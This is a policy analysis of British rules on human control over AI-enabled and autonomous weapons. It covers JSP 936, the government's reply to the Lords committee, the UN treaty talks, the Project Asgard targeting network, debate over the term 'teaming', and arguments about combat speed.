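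The committee found context-appropriate control difficult to define and did not set a minimum level. It said that judging whether a weapon has enough control, or setting a minimum, means weighing how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operator is trained, and where, when and for how long the system operates.

The government answered each recommendation in February 2024. These replies bear most directly on human involvement:

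| What the committee wanted | What the government replied |
|---|---|
| Definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Human control at every stage, especially in selecting and attacking targets | Agreed, and said its approach already covered the whole life of a weapon |
| Meaningful human control in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon, so that somebody is accountable | Agreed, through context-appropriate human involvement |
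| Operators with the training and confidence to overrule the system | Agreed, though operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Proof to Parliament that legal reviews work for weapons that keep learning, with thresholds for a new review | Said a "material" change would call for another review, but set no threshold |
| A swift international agreement banning weapons that cannot comply with the law | Said existing law was effective, and promised to stay active in the talks |
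| A ban on AI in nuclear command and control | Repeated its promise of human political control |
| Comparison of autonomous weapons with human-operated ones | Said research would cover this, but that improving the human-machine team came first |

The government rejected the definitions because it feared that campaigners would use them as the basis for a ban. The committee defined a "fully autonomous" weapon as one that, once activated, could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. The munition over the farmland fits that definition, but it might not be fully autonomous under the ministry's usage, because somebody set its parameters.

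The government also made the more technical objection that the committee's definitions concern what a system could do, regardless of the controls people place on it. They might therefore cover a weapon that can choose targets but that its users never allow to do so. This is a reasonable complaint about the drafting, and the government could have resolved it by writing a better definition.

Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* thought the reply merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen. That criticism is fair on definitions and the treaty, but the government conceded more on training and testing, and promised detailed internal rules. When the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, Lord Lisvane called AI in weapons "a fast-moving subject" (Hansard, 2024).

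### What JSP 936 requires before a system is used

The promised rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. The ministry published this version in November 2024. "Must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. Before anyone uses an AI system, the main compulsory steps are as follows:

| Who | What they must do |
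|---|---|
| Project team | Take legal advice, and assess the ethical risks at the start and after any important change |
| Project team | State, for each agreed use, where people are involved and who is accountable |
| Project team | Analyse which functions go to people and which to AI, in every mode of operation |
| Project team | Define the conditions in which the system will work, and put limits on its behaviour, for example by area, time or function |
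| Testers | Test it across those conditions, including unusual cases, and show that it behaves safely outside them |
| Responsible AI Senior Officer | Make sure that ethical assurance is in place, and accept the risk when the system passes into use |
| Second Permanent Secretary (one of the ministry's top civil servants), or exceptionally a minister | Approve any system whose ethical risk is severe or critical |

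Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance. Once a system is in service, its users must monitor its performance and its surroundings. If it behaves outside acceptable limits, they must withdraw it until somebody at the right level has reviewed it.

These steps would add a good deal to the 2022 policy for the loitering munition. The team would have to justify the six hours, test the software on civilian lorries and name the person accountable for releasing it. If a commander wanted to use the munition near a town instead of in a desert, the team would have to review how people controlled it.

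The policy has two weaknesses. First, the team must state where people are involved, but no rule sets how much involvement is enough. "The commander sets the area and time limit, and nobody can intervene afterwards" would be a complete answer. Second, the ministry bases the risk rating, which determines who approves the system, on the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. A dangerous weapon with impressive safeguards on paper could therefore get a moderate rating, and the service that wants it could approve it without higher approval. The ministry singles out AI that applies physical force for "special attention", but the requirement to refer such projects to its AI policy unit seems to depend on the same rating.

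The ministry defines a system's dependability as how far a user can rely on it to operate safely, securely and correctly in a given context, which includes the task, the surroundings and the human involvement. The more people rely on the system, the more evidence they need. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude people hold towards the system. The ministry says that trusting AI does not mean giving up all control over it, and it wants training to help users "calibrate their trust". The munition might be dependable in a desert but not over farmland, even if its operator trusts it equally in both.

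JSP 936 is binding, but its cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. A team that cannot comply must understand the risk and plan how it will comply later. By 2025, every major defence organisation had appointed its senior officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026) still examines practical problems in applying the directive. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026.

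### Faster adoption and the loss of the ethics panel

The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 made speed the priority. It called for a Digital Targeting Web to link sensors, commanders and weapons. The UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* cites the review's demand for urgent change as the reason for creating a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. The government did not replace the 2022 test, so the same rules govern a much faster programme.

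In August 2026 Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. Under JSP 936, a Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that foreign AI and data meet British policy before the forces use them. This check could take a lot of work if the data arrive quickly and were labelled by members of another country's army. Cole and Wilkinson want the new government to make testing mandatory and to be more open about how it applies its rules. JSP 936 already requires much of this testing within the ministry, so the lack of openness is the larger gap.

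The ministry set up the AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, which gave outsiders one way to see how it applied its principles. The members came from universities, industry, the armed forces and civil society, and included Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. The panel helped write the five principles but had no part in the 2022 policy on lethal autonomous weapons. It could only advise, and the Second Permanent Secretary, whom it advised, was also its chair.

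The Lords committee wanted the panel to publish its papers and examine autonomous weapons. The government promised to publish the panel's minutes and said that weapons were already within its remit. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that members were preparing to hear from the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency about applying JSP 936, and record the warning that "Responsible AI is not free". The panel reportedly last met in December 2025, and its successor has yet to meet. Ministers have therefore gone about a year without this outside advice, and in that time they announced Storm Fighter and the partnership with Ukraine.

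### Britain's position at the UN

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2025, 42 states declared a draft set of rules ready for formal negotiation. They included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but not Britain, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The United Kingdom (2025) did call the talks "constructive and detailed". Two months later, an MP asked whether the government supported treaty negotiations in 2027. The Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons*, answered that the convention and its expert group were the right forum.

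Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate a treaty by August 2026. On 4 September the expert group agreed its proposals by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. An earlier draft would have required "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported in March. Many of the states that wanted a treaty could therefore accept flexible wording like Britain's, and the harder question was whether it should be binding.

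The conference that could have opened treaty negotiations ended on 21 November 2026 without doing so. Russia led the opposition. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the parties agreed only to work out, by consensus, an instrument that may not be legally binding, and will continue talks until 2028.

Accounts of Britain's part are less clear. The Guardian listed it with France, Germany, Japan and others that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The same summary describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or willing to consider one. A government could hold both positions if it was willing to negotiate but wanted a weak result. Resisting a binding law is consistent with what the British government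 told the Lords in 2024, when it called existing law an effective framework and worried that adversaries would use new legal instruments to constrain British research while ignoring the rules.

### Whether a weapon could fail the test

The ministry is right that no single level of control suits every weapon. Requiring a person to approve each shot could slow a ship's defences enough for a missile to sink it, and would add little safety if the only fast objects in the sky were missiles. The same rule would be sensible for a drone over a city. Technology also changes quickly, so a detailed rule from 2022 might now prohibit harmless systems and allow dangerous ones.

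But this is an argument for different minimums, and the ministry has published none. In the cover note to JSP 936, it declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. It accepts that some ideas may be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team can succeed by following the process. If a design falls short, the team can change the weapon or the arrangements around it until someone in the organisation that wants the weapon judges the human involvement to be appropriate.

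Many useful legal tests are just as vague. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and no statute lists everything that counts as careless. The test works because courts apply it to real accidents and publish their decisions, so drivers and insurers learn what counts. The ministry applies its own test mostly in private, so although officials may well have rejected weapons for lack of human involvement, the public has no body of decisions showing where the limit lies.

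The ministry could keep its flexibility and still set minimum levels of human involvement for broad classes of weapon. For munitions that seek vehicles on land, it might limit the time between a person's last look at the area and the attack, with a longer limit for empty desert. Missile defence at sea could have its own rule. An enemy who knew the limits might hide until the time ran out, so the ministry could keep them secret but show them to a parliamentary committee. The government has already promised to share suitable information about classified programmes with Parliament. If the limit for farmland were 30 minutes, a six-hour mission without a communications link would break it, and the committee could ask why anyone had approved the mission.

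## Whether "teaming" fairly describes autonomous weapons

Before the 2022 policy, ministers answered questions about autonomous weapons mainly by citing a definition, which the UK Ministry of Defence reprinted in the 2018 teaming note. It required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and to act on that understanding to bring about a desired result. No machine in 2018 could understand what a commander wanted and why, so by this definition Britain had no autonomous weapons, however little supervision its weapons needed. Ministers could also truthfully say they had no plans to develop any.

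Critics have attacked both the definition and the weapons, and some of their arguments also count against calling a weapon part of a team. But whether "team" is an accurate name is a separate question from whether a weapon is lawful or safe. The name could be misleading even if the weapon is lawful, and changing it would not make a dangerous weapon safer.

### A definition that no weapon could meet

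The definition excluded even the British missile Brimstone, because the missile does not understand why its operators want a target destroyed. In The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk of RUSI says the missile's first version can find and destroy vehicles by itself inside an area its operators have assigned. Bronk considered it the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the Ukraine war up to then.

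In an April 2018 report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the government's definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries and asked the government to bring it into line within eight months (Article 36's *Lords AI committee*). A week after the report, Mark Lancaster, a defence minister, rejected calls for a change. The ministry later explained in a written answer that countries at the UN talks had not agreed on a definition (Parallel Parliament). This was true, but the committee had asked only for a definition "the same, or similar" to those in use elsewhere, which did not require every government to agree first. In a Lords debate that November, one speaker complained that the government was still waiting for the UN experts and keeping its own definition in the meantime (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)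 Debate* (2018)).

Drone Wars UK's *Off the Leash* documented that the ministry was meanwhile funding research that could help companies build armed autonomous drones. Drone Wars UK thought this conflicted with the "no plans" statement. Under the official definition there was no conflict, because an autonomous system had to understand its orders, and a drone that chose and attacked its own targets would still not do so.

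### Article 36's reading of the 2018 note

The campaign group Article 36 published its analysis of the teaming note in July 2018, two months after the note itself. It found "some welcome flexibility" in Annex A, where DCDC presented the official definition as suited to legal and ethical debates and described other uses of the word. Because the annex treated autonomy as a matter of degree, Article 36 thought it could open a discussion of how to balance AI and direct human control in each function of a weapon. The group credited much of this flexibility to campaigners and members of parliament, especially the Lords committee. But the committee had reported only a month before DCDC published the note, so earlier pressure probably had more influence.

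Article 36 was still dissatisfied because DCDC had not withdrawn the definition and the ministry had not explained what human control it considered necessary. The annex also repeated the "no plans" statement, which the group said could appear progressive without constraining what Britain developed.

Article 36 and the Lords committee wanted different remedies. Article 36 advised Britain not to rush into a new definition, since governments disagreed about how to write one. It wanted officials to set out the human control needed when someone identifies a target and chooses to use force at a particular place and time. It also asked Britain to support treaty negotiations and to bring civilian departments into the debate. Article 36 had the better remedy, because a new definition would have settled which weapons a rule covered but not what the rule required.

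### What became of the definition

The government moved partway towards Article 36's position in 2022, when it adopted its test of context-appropriate human involvement. In a 2024 submission to the UN, quoted in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, it defined "fully autonomous" weapons as those that operate without such involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. A machine no longer had to understand anything to meet this definition. The government added that no state should develop such weapons.

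The new wording improves on the old because it makes a real promise, but the promise is circular and no firmer than the ministry's test. Any weapon the ministry approves under that test is, by the ministry's own account, not fully autonomous, so "We have no plans for fully autonomous weapons" now means roughly "we have no plans to break our own policy".

The meaning of "autonomous" on its own is less clear. When the Lords debated a later committee's report in April 2024, Lord Browne said peers understood that the government used NATO's definition, which leaves terms such as "desired" and "goals" unexplained (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024)). Professor Christian Enemark told that committee that the government seemed more comfortable talking about "AI-enabled weapons", according to the UK Parliament transcript. The committee preferred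 a scale, as DCDC had in Annex A. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* sets out five steps, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous". A highly autonomous system makes independent decisions within goals that people have defined. Brimstone would arguably belong near the top of this scale.

### How Project Asgard works

Project Asgard, the British Army's network for finding and striking targets, is a harder case than a missile because people and software share the work. Dstl helped Army headquarters create the concept. According to Army Technology's *Next UK ASGARD iteration test due to take place in Q2 2026*, the idea came out of high-level discussions in July 2024, companies received contracts in January 2025, and the Army tested it that May. The trial took place in Estonia during a NATO exercise.

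According to Rozouvan's *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* (2025), a strike begins when a drone, a radar or a soldier spots something. AI then identifies it, ranks it against other targets and suggests a weapon. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025) reports that in the Estonian trial, software from the company Helsing picked out the targets, which then went to a stage called PRIISM for legal review, an estimate of the harm to civilians and their property, and the choice of weapon. One of the weapons was the DART 250, a jet-powered attack drone with a range of 250 kilometres.

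For now, the system has a "human in the loop". Drone Wars UK cites a newspaper report that the system could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out if ethical and legal considerations changed.

The British Army says work that took hours now takes minutes. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies with four-year contracts to develop decision-support software for Asgard (Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026)). By that summer a corps headquarters had used Asgard in an exercise under Charing Cross in London, according to Soldier's *Underground op at Charing Cross* (2026). Drone Wars UK says the Defence Investment Plan includes £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web, which Asgard is part of.

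### Whether a person takes part in each decision

Drone Wars UK argues that faster targeting reduces people to "merely rubber-stamping" what the machine produces. It is criticising the phrase "human in the loop", but the argument applies at least as well to "team", since someone who hears that an officer and a program are a team will probably picture the officer taking part in each decision.

With Asgard, an officer does take part, but how much the officer contributes depends on what reaches the screen. If the target arrives already identified and ranked, with a legal review, a damage estimate and a weapon attached, the officer may have little to do except agree. DCDC warned of this in 2018, when it described the illusion of a human decision. An American case suggests how the workload can grow. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg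 investigation in which officials said staff had matched potential targets in days, rather than the weeks or months this took in earlier conflicts. They had to reassess and approve more than a thousand targets. This makes the worry reasonable, though it does not prove that anybody approved a target without thinking.

The ministry replies that it never promised a person would be involved in every decision. The defence minister Lord Minto said the main safeguard was human involvement throughout a system's life, according to Computer Weekly. DCDC's example of a teammate was a machine that might report only every three days. The official usage is therefore consistent, but it differs greatly from what most people mean by a team.

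Supporters of teaming have a stricter definition that would exclude some weapons. Kaushal and colleagues require the person and the machine to change each other's behaviour, and exclude full autonomy. Asgard would qualify if an officer's rejections affected what the software did next, but Brimstone would not after launch, because nobody can influence it then.

In May 2026, two Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference, but the Financial Times reports that one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones, aimed at a Russian facility, had locked on to the wrong one by themselves. If so, calling them members of a team would describe the planning and launch but not the final choice of target. The criticism of "teaming" is right about weapons that have lost contact with people, but it is much weaker when an officer can still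 veto an attack.

### Who answers for a mistake

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, criticises the teaming note by name. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that British and American forces assume people will stay in charge and simply add the machine's strengths to their own. She contends that working with AI changes how people decide, and that the ability to choose and act becomes "distributed", meaning that it depends on how the person and the machine interact and no longer belongs wholly to either.

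An accountability gap can arise when so many people and programs contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it. The person nearest the machine can also become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a decision they hardly influenced, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Suppose Asgard's software identifies a vehicle beside a farmhouse as a rocket launcher. The damage estimate is low, an officer approves the strike after 20 seconds, and the vehicle turns out to be a grain lorry. The engineers can point out that an officer approved the target, while the officer can point out that the software had identified it and the procedure allowed no time to check.

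DCDC asked for "effective mechanisms to demonstrate meaningful human accountability", and the ministry's 2024 rules require project teams to name who is accountable for each agreed use. This deals with the gap, because someone is always named. It does little about the crumple zone, and could make it worse if the person named is the officer with 20 seconds. It would be fairer to also hold accountable whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough.

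Bode's argument is a stronger objection to "tool" than to "team". She objects partly because the forces already think of AI as a tool, whatever they call it. She wants them to acknowledge that a human-machine team is a new entity that behaves differently from its parts. An investigator who thought of Asgard as a tool might ask only whether the officer had used it badly, while one who thought of it as a team would be more likely to examine the software, the procedure and the time limit too.

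### Whether practice lowers the standard

*Meaning-less human control*, a report by Bode and Tom Watts co-published by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, concludes that human control over air defence systems has diminished. POST cites an estimate that 89 countries have these systems. Their operators may have only seconds to authorise an attack, and Bode argues that people come to accept such practices as normal when nobody regulates them. Her team repeated the concern in The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), warning that some current practices seem to unintentionally make a "compromised, diminished quality of human agency" acceptable.

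DCDC predicted something similar in paragraph 4.22 of the 2018 note, but was not worried by it. As automation spreads and proves safe enough, it wrote, "norms of trust and public appetites can be expected to follow". DCDC expected people to relax because a technology had proved safe, whereas Bode fears they will relax because they have got used to it. One way to tell which is happening is to check whether evidence of safety came before people relaxed. In its announcements about Asgard, the Army has emphasised speed, range and lethality, not how often the software picks the wrong target.

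In the same paragraph, DCDC offered the best reply to the critics. It said that some highly automated weapons might comply with the law of war better than less automated ones, and that a state might then struggle to justify not using them. In that case, insisting on more human control could kill more civilians. DCDC raised this only as a possibility and gave no evidence for it.

Better accuracy would not settle the question either, because the Army might also strike more targets. Suppose officers working alone misidentify 4% of targets and Asgard cuts this to 2%, but the Army can now strike 300 targets in the time it once took to strike 100. Mistaken strikes would rise from four to six. More civilians could die even though each strike would be more likely to be lawful.

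British ministers' language seems to be loosening. In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but also that Britain must be able to take the human out "when required". He insisted that this was consistent with policy, and he had a point, because the 2022 test does not require anyone to be able to stop an attack. Bode's account fits ministers' public statements better than it fits the written rule, which was already permissive.

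The AutoPractices team, which drew on 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields, also offers a way to check for the erosion it describes. It says a person exercises agency if they can understand and reasonably foresee what the system will do, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects the system's use. The officer in the grain lorry example met the last condition, because they could have stopped the strike, but had too little time to deliberate. Checking these conditions is more informative than asking whether the officer and Asgard were a team.

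### Whether the word lends machines human qualities

Bode lists people's tendency to treat machines as if they had minds among the things they bring to their work with AI, and the word "teammate" could encourage it. DCDC wrote of "AI assistants" with which the forces must "train and grow", and a minister has since called an uncrewed fighter a guardian angel. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark instead treats AI as a technology that replaces a person's control of a specific function with a machine's, whereas the language of teaming suggests that the machine has joined the person.

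In fairness, DCDC was blunt about the limits of machines. It wrote that AI "lacks actual intelligence", and that no machine in the era of narrow AI has autonomy in the ethical or legal sense. But this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the note, because the ministry relied on machines' lack of understanding to deny that its weapons were autonomous, then chose the word "teaming", which suggests understanding. A soldier might expect a teammate to hold fire when something is obviously wrong, and most weapons will not. Whether a machine can share a goal at all is a separate question. Dstl could easily test the word's effect by giving two groups of officers the same targeting software, calling it a teammate for one group and a tool for the other, and counting how many bad recommendations each group accepts.

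### Whether another name would change a decision

The way autonomous weapons are described seems to affect public consent. Krause found that opposition to lethal autonomous systems falls significantly when the description gives some context and avoids framing their use as a matter of life or death or of machines acting without people. The finding concerns framing in general, not the word "team", but it gives critics a reason to care what ministers call these weapons.

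Inside the ministry, a new name for Asgard would change less:

| Decision about Asgard | Would "tool" or "weapon system" change it? |
|---|---|
| Whether an officer may lawfully strike a particular target | No, the law of war applies whatever the name |
| Who is accountable | No, the 2024 rules cover all defence AI |
| How much officers should check its recommendations | Perhaps, if "team" makes them too trusting |
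| Whether lawyers review it before use | It should not |
| Whether the 2022 test covers the whole network | "Weapon system" might |

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges Britain to review the legality of new means and methods of warfare as well as new weapons. Software that recommends targets should therefore be reviewed even if it is not called a weapon.

The 2022 test applies to weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In Asgard, a program identifies targets, an officer selects one and a drone attacks it, so officials who assess each part separately will find none that does all three. If they treated the network as one weapon system, they would have to ask what the officer's approval contributes and what would happen without it. Removing that approval could turn Asgard into a weapon that does all three by itself, even if the drones stayed the same.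 The ministry would do better to apply the test to the whole network now, while the 26 companies are still writing the software that supports the officer's decision.

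## Combat speed and the time left for human decisions

The usual argument for taking an officer's approval out of a network like Asgard is that the officer is too slow. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In combat, the side that acts faster wins.
2. Machines decide faster than people.
3. Rivals will take people out of their decisions to gain that speed.
4. Britain must therefore do the same.

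DCDC accepted the first two premises, at least for air combat, in its 2018 example of uncrewed aircraft outfighting human pilots. It also described a race for AI, but a government can want better AI and still keep people in charge of it. DCDC did not accept the conclusion, because it wanted people to remain responsible and accountable.

The third premise has since become a common complaint about safeguards. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) report frequently hearing that safeguards that slow British forces create an unacceptable risk, because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by legal and ethical rules. The Financial Times reported that by May 2026 some officials wanted to make human involvement in choosing targets optional.

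People who make this argument often treat two different problems as one. An attack can leave too little time for anyone to think, and there can be more decisions than people to make them.

### Thirty seconds to stop a missile

The curve of the Earth hides low-flying missiles from ships. A radar 25 metres above the sea first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 30 kilometres away. If the missile travels at 1,000 metres a second, roughly three times the speed of sound, it reaches the ship about 30 seconds later.

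The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the ship's interceptors fly as fast as the missile. If an officer approves a launch after 10 seconds, the interceptor meets the missile 10 kilometres out. If it misses and the crew takes two seconds to notice and fire again, the second interceptor meets the missile at 4 kilometres. If the officer takes 20 seconds, the first interceptor meets the missile at 5 kilometres and a second would meet it at 1.5, which is probably too close to help. If each shot has a 70% chance of success, the extra ten seconds raise the chance that the missile gets through from 9% to 30%.

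That drawback seems hard to justify as a way to prevent a worse mistake, such as shooting down an airliner, because an airliner flies at about 250 metres a second and would take two minutes to cover the same distance. Before the ship sails, its officers could let the system fire by itself at anything faster than 600 metres a second and leave slower objects for a person to judge. Some missiles fly as slowly as airliners, but they also leave the officer more time.

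Earlier detection also leaves more time for human decisions. An aircraft that spotted the fast missile 150 kilometres away would give the crew two and a half minutes. A navy that wants more time can therefore spend money on sensors as well as on faster software.

The speed argument is convincing for fast missiles, and British policy already accepts it by allowing Phalanx to fire automatically. According to Sari (2026), militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Sari expects better AI to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places. A system can use speed to distinguish a missile from an airliner, but not a rocket launcher from a grain lorry.

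### A thousand targets an hour

On land, the difficulty is often the number of decisions. Suppose a network produces 1,000 possible targets an hour and an officer needs three minutes to review each one. That is 3,000 minutes of work, which would take 50 officers reviewing without a pause, or 75 if each can concentrate for only 40 minutes in the hour. In a headquarters with ten officers reviewing without a pause, each would have 36 seconds per target.

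The American think tank CSET has estimated that one AI system could let small army teams make up to "1,000 tactical decisions an hour", according to Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*. The rates that armed forces have reported or said they want are much lower:

| Case | Rate | Officers reviewing at any moment, at three minutes each | Source |
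|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 hours of the US strikes on Iran, February 2026 | Nearly 900 strikes | 4 | Tollast and colleagues |
| Strikes supported by Ukraine's DELTA system, 2025 | Up to 2,000 successful strikes a day | 5 | POST |
| A European general's ambition | 3,000 targets a day | 7 | Tollast and colleagues |
| The example above | 1,000 targets an hour | 50 | |

At three minutes each, even the general's 3,000 targets a day would need only about 20 officers working in shifts. The real number would be higher, because targets arrive in bursts and officers have to reject some of them. Three minutes is also far too short to assess a building in a town. At 30 minutes per target, the work would need nearly 190 officers.

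A force can clear a queue of targets awaiting review by adding reviewers, though this would be expensive. Adding a second officer does not lengthen the 30 seconds available to respond to a missile. But armed forces also hope to save staff. Tollast and colleagues point out that digital targeting platforms reduce the number of people needed by automating many of their tasks or making those tasks redundant. A force that cuts staff as a result may then have too few people to check what the platform produces, and conclude that people are the bottleneck.

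### The Digital Targeting Web

Britain's main investment in faster targeting is the Digital Targeting Web, a set of systems that will link sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. The Army's contributions include Asgard, while the Navy contributes the Maritime Fighting Web and the RAF contributes NEXUS.

The Digital Targeting Web is meant to "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess" faster than an adversary can, according to the UK government's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026). The book, a guide for companies that might supply the technology, sets out six challenges, from sharing data securely to training users, and requires the web to keep working when the enemy cuts or jams communications.

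The government announced £1 billion for the web in 2025. Ministers promised a first usable version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. POST warned in a May 2026 briefing that the web could be delayed by delays to the Digital Backbone, the shared infrastructure it depends on.

The Digital Targeting Web's progress is hard to judge from outside. In October 2025, RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* noted a "dearth of outcome metrics". By November 2026, Noah Sylvia had concluded in RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* that the initiative had strong foundations but gaps in implementation. Sylvia recommended exercises at realistic scale that would measure battlefield results as well as whether the data flowed. Those exercises could also test how long officers need to review a target properly.

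In official language, the web connects "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". Deciders analyse what the sensors find and choose a response. In a hypothetical example from POST, a warship detects drones approaching a British base on an island and destroys some of them. Human deciders at a headquarters confirm the threat from the remaining drones and order an RAF jet to shoot them down.

In POST's other example, a radar detects a suspected tank and a commander learns that a drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best nearby weapon. The example ends before anyone approves the shot. POST may have left out approval for brevity, but that step matters most in determining how much control the commander has.

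The UK government asks suppliers for "Human-Machine Teaming" to shorten the targeting process. In its example, AI identifies possible threats, ranks them and makes recommendations, while drones change course automatically to keep watch. Human operators "validate AI outputs" to make sure they comply with the rules of engagement.

The requirement that people stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", is badly worded. Taken literally, it means that the machine takes the decisions. The rest of the passage suggests that the drafter meant the AI should augment human decision making, but companies will write software to meet these requirements, so the ministry should correct the sentence.

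### "Human by exception"

One of the Challenge Book's guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". Under this principle, suppliers should design for machine-speed operations and write policy into the software's code. They should also make the system explainable and keep tamper-proof records of its decisions.

The team building the web went further in slides for an industry day in March 2026. Tollast and colleagues quote one of its strategic principles as "automation by default, human by exception". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reporting on slides for suppliers on 13 November 2026, gave the phrase as "autonomous by default, human by exception".

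The change of word matters because the ministry distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. Few people would object to software that automatically sends a satellite picture to the right desk, but many would object to software that chooses what to attack and consults someone only when it is unsure. Neither version of the phrase specifies which steps it covers or what counts as an exception.

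The principle is also hard to reconcile with the Challenge Book, in which operators routinely validate the AI's outputs. The two would be consistent if "by default" meant moving and sorting data, and every decision to attack counted as an exception. If the ministry means that, it should tell the people who will use the system. Tollast and colleagues found that practitioners often had no common understanding of how their roles would change. "Human by exception" also doesn't explain what human control the ministry considers necessary, which Article 36 asked it to do in 2018.

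Another principle in the March slides was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that this "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards". Legal reviews and technical checks are extra steps, so they cannot speed up targeting. Their research had funding from Leonardo, Thales and two other technology companies, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to military technology.

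Their criticism is a little too sweeping, because a good safeguard can be faster than the one it replaces. If the software holds an up-to-date list of protected sites, an officer can learn in a second that a building is a hospital, without telephoning a lawyer. Officers can also learn from thorough testing which of the software's outputs to check most carefully.

The principle that safeguards "must" not slow the process fails when a check reveals a real problem. Suppose a lawyer finds that a proposed strike needs another hour of surveillance because nobody knows who is in the building. That hour slows the operation, but it may be the only thing that prevents an unlawful attack, and the principle gives officers a reason to skip it. Other ministry officials told Tollast and colleagues that they wanted to increase speed and capacity while maintaining quality. This is a better aim, although it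 does not settle whether speed or quality comes first when they conflict.

Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". "Inevitably" is too strong, because a quick strike could destroy a rocket launcher before it fires on a town. Cole's warning is more plausible when the army uses the time it saves to attack more targets.

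### When speed decides a fight

Speed matters most when a target will soon shoot or move. If a rocket launcher leaves its position five minutes after firing, a shell that lands after six minutes will miss it. A three-minute human review could therefore make the shell arrive too late.

Removing human review speeds up an attack less when other steps take most of the time. If an attack drone takes 25 minutes to reach a supply depot, removing a three-minute review cuts the total from 28 minutes to 25, or about 11%. Because the depot will still be there, the commander would gain almost nothing from the time saved and would lose a check on the attack.

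A fast decision can also help the enemy. Armed forces can locate headquarters and air defence units by their radio and radar signals, so an enemy can transmit false ones. A network that fires at the first convincing signal will waste ammunition on decoys. Tollast and colleagues think that, partly because of this risk, people will have to work through several stages before many strikes, which will limit how much targeting can speed up.

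Hitting targets quickly is no great advantage if they are the wrong kind. Tollast and colleagues give the example of surveillance aircraft hunting for drone crews when they could have been looking for supply depots. If units strike whatever they find first, an army may wear its opponent down without defeating it. Israel's war in Gaza and the American and Israeli war with Iran were historic for the speed and scale of their targeting, but as of August 2026 Tollast and colleagues did not yet consider either a strategic victory.

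A faster force also makes more strikes before anyone notices a fault. Suppose a software update causes the system to mistake one model of civilian lorry for a launcher, and this affects 3% of strikes. If staff take two hours to discover the mistake, a force making 10 strikes an hour will probably have hit one lorry at most, while one making 100 an hour will have hit about six.

The strike on a school in Minab during the Iran war reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children, and later accounts blamed human error. The Pentagon had also cut the offices that worked to protect civilians, so the effect of speed is hard to separate from the effect of those cuts. The case is still a warning against assuming that human involvement makes an attack safe.

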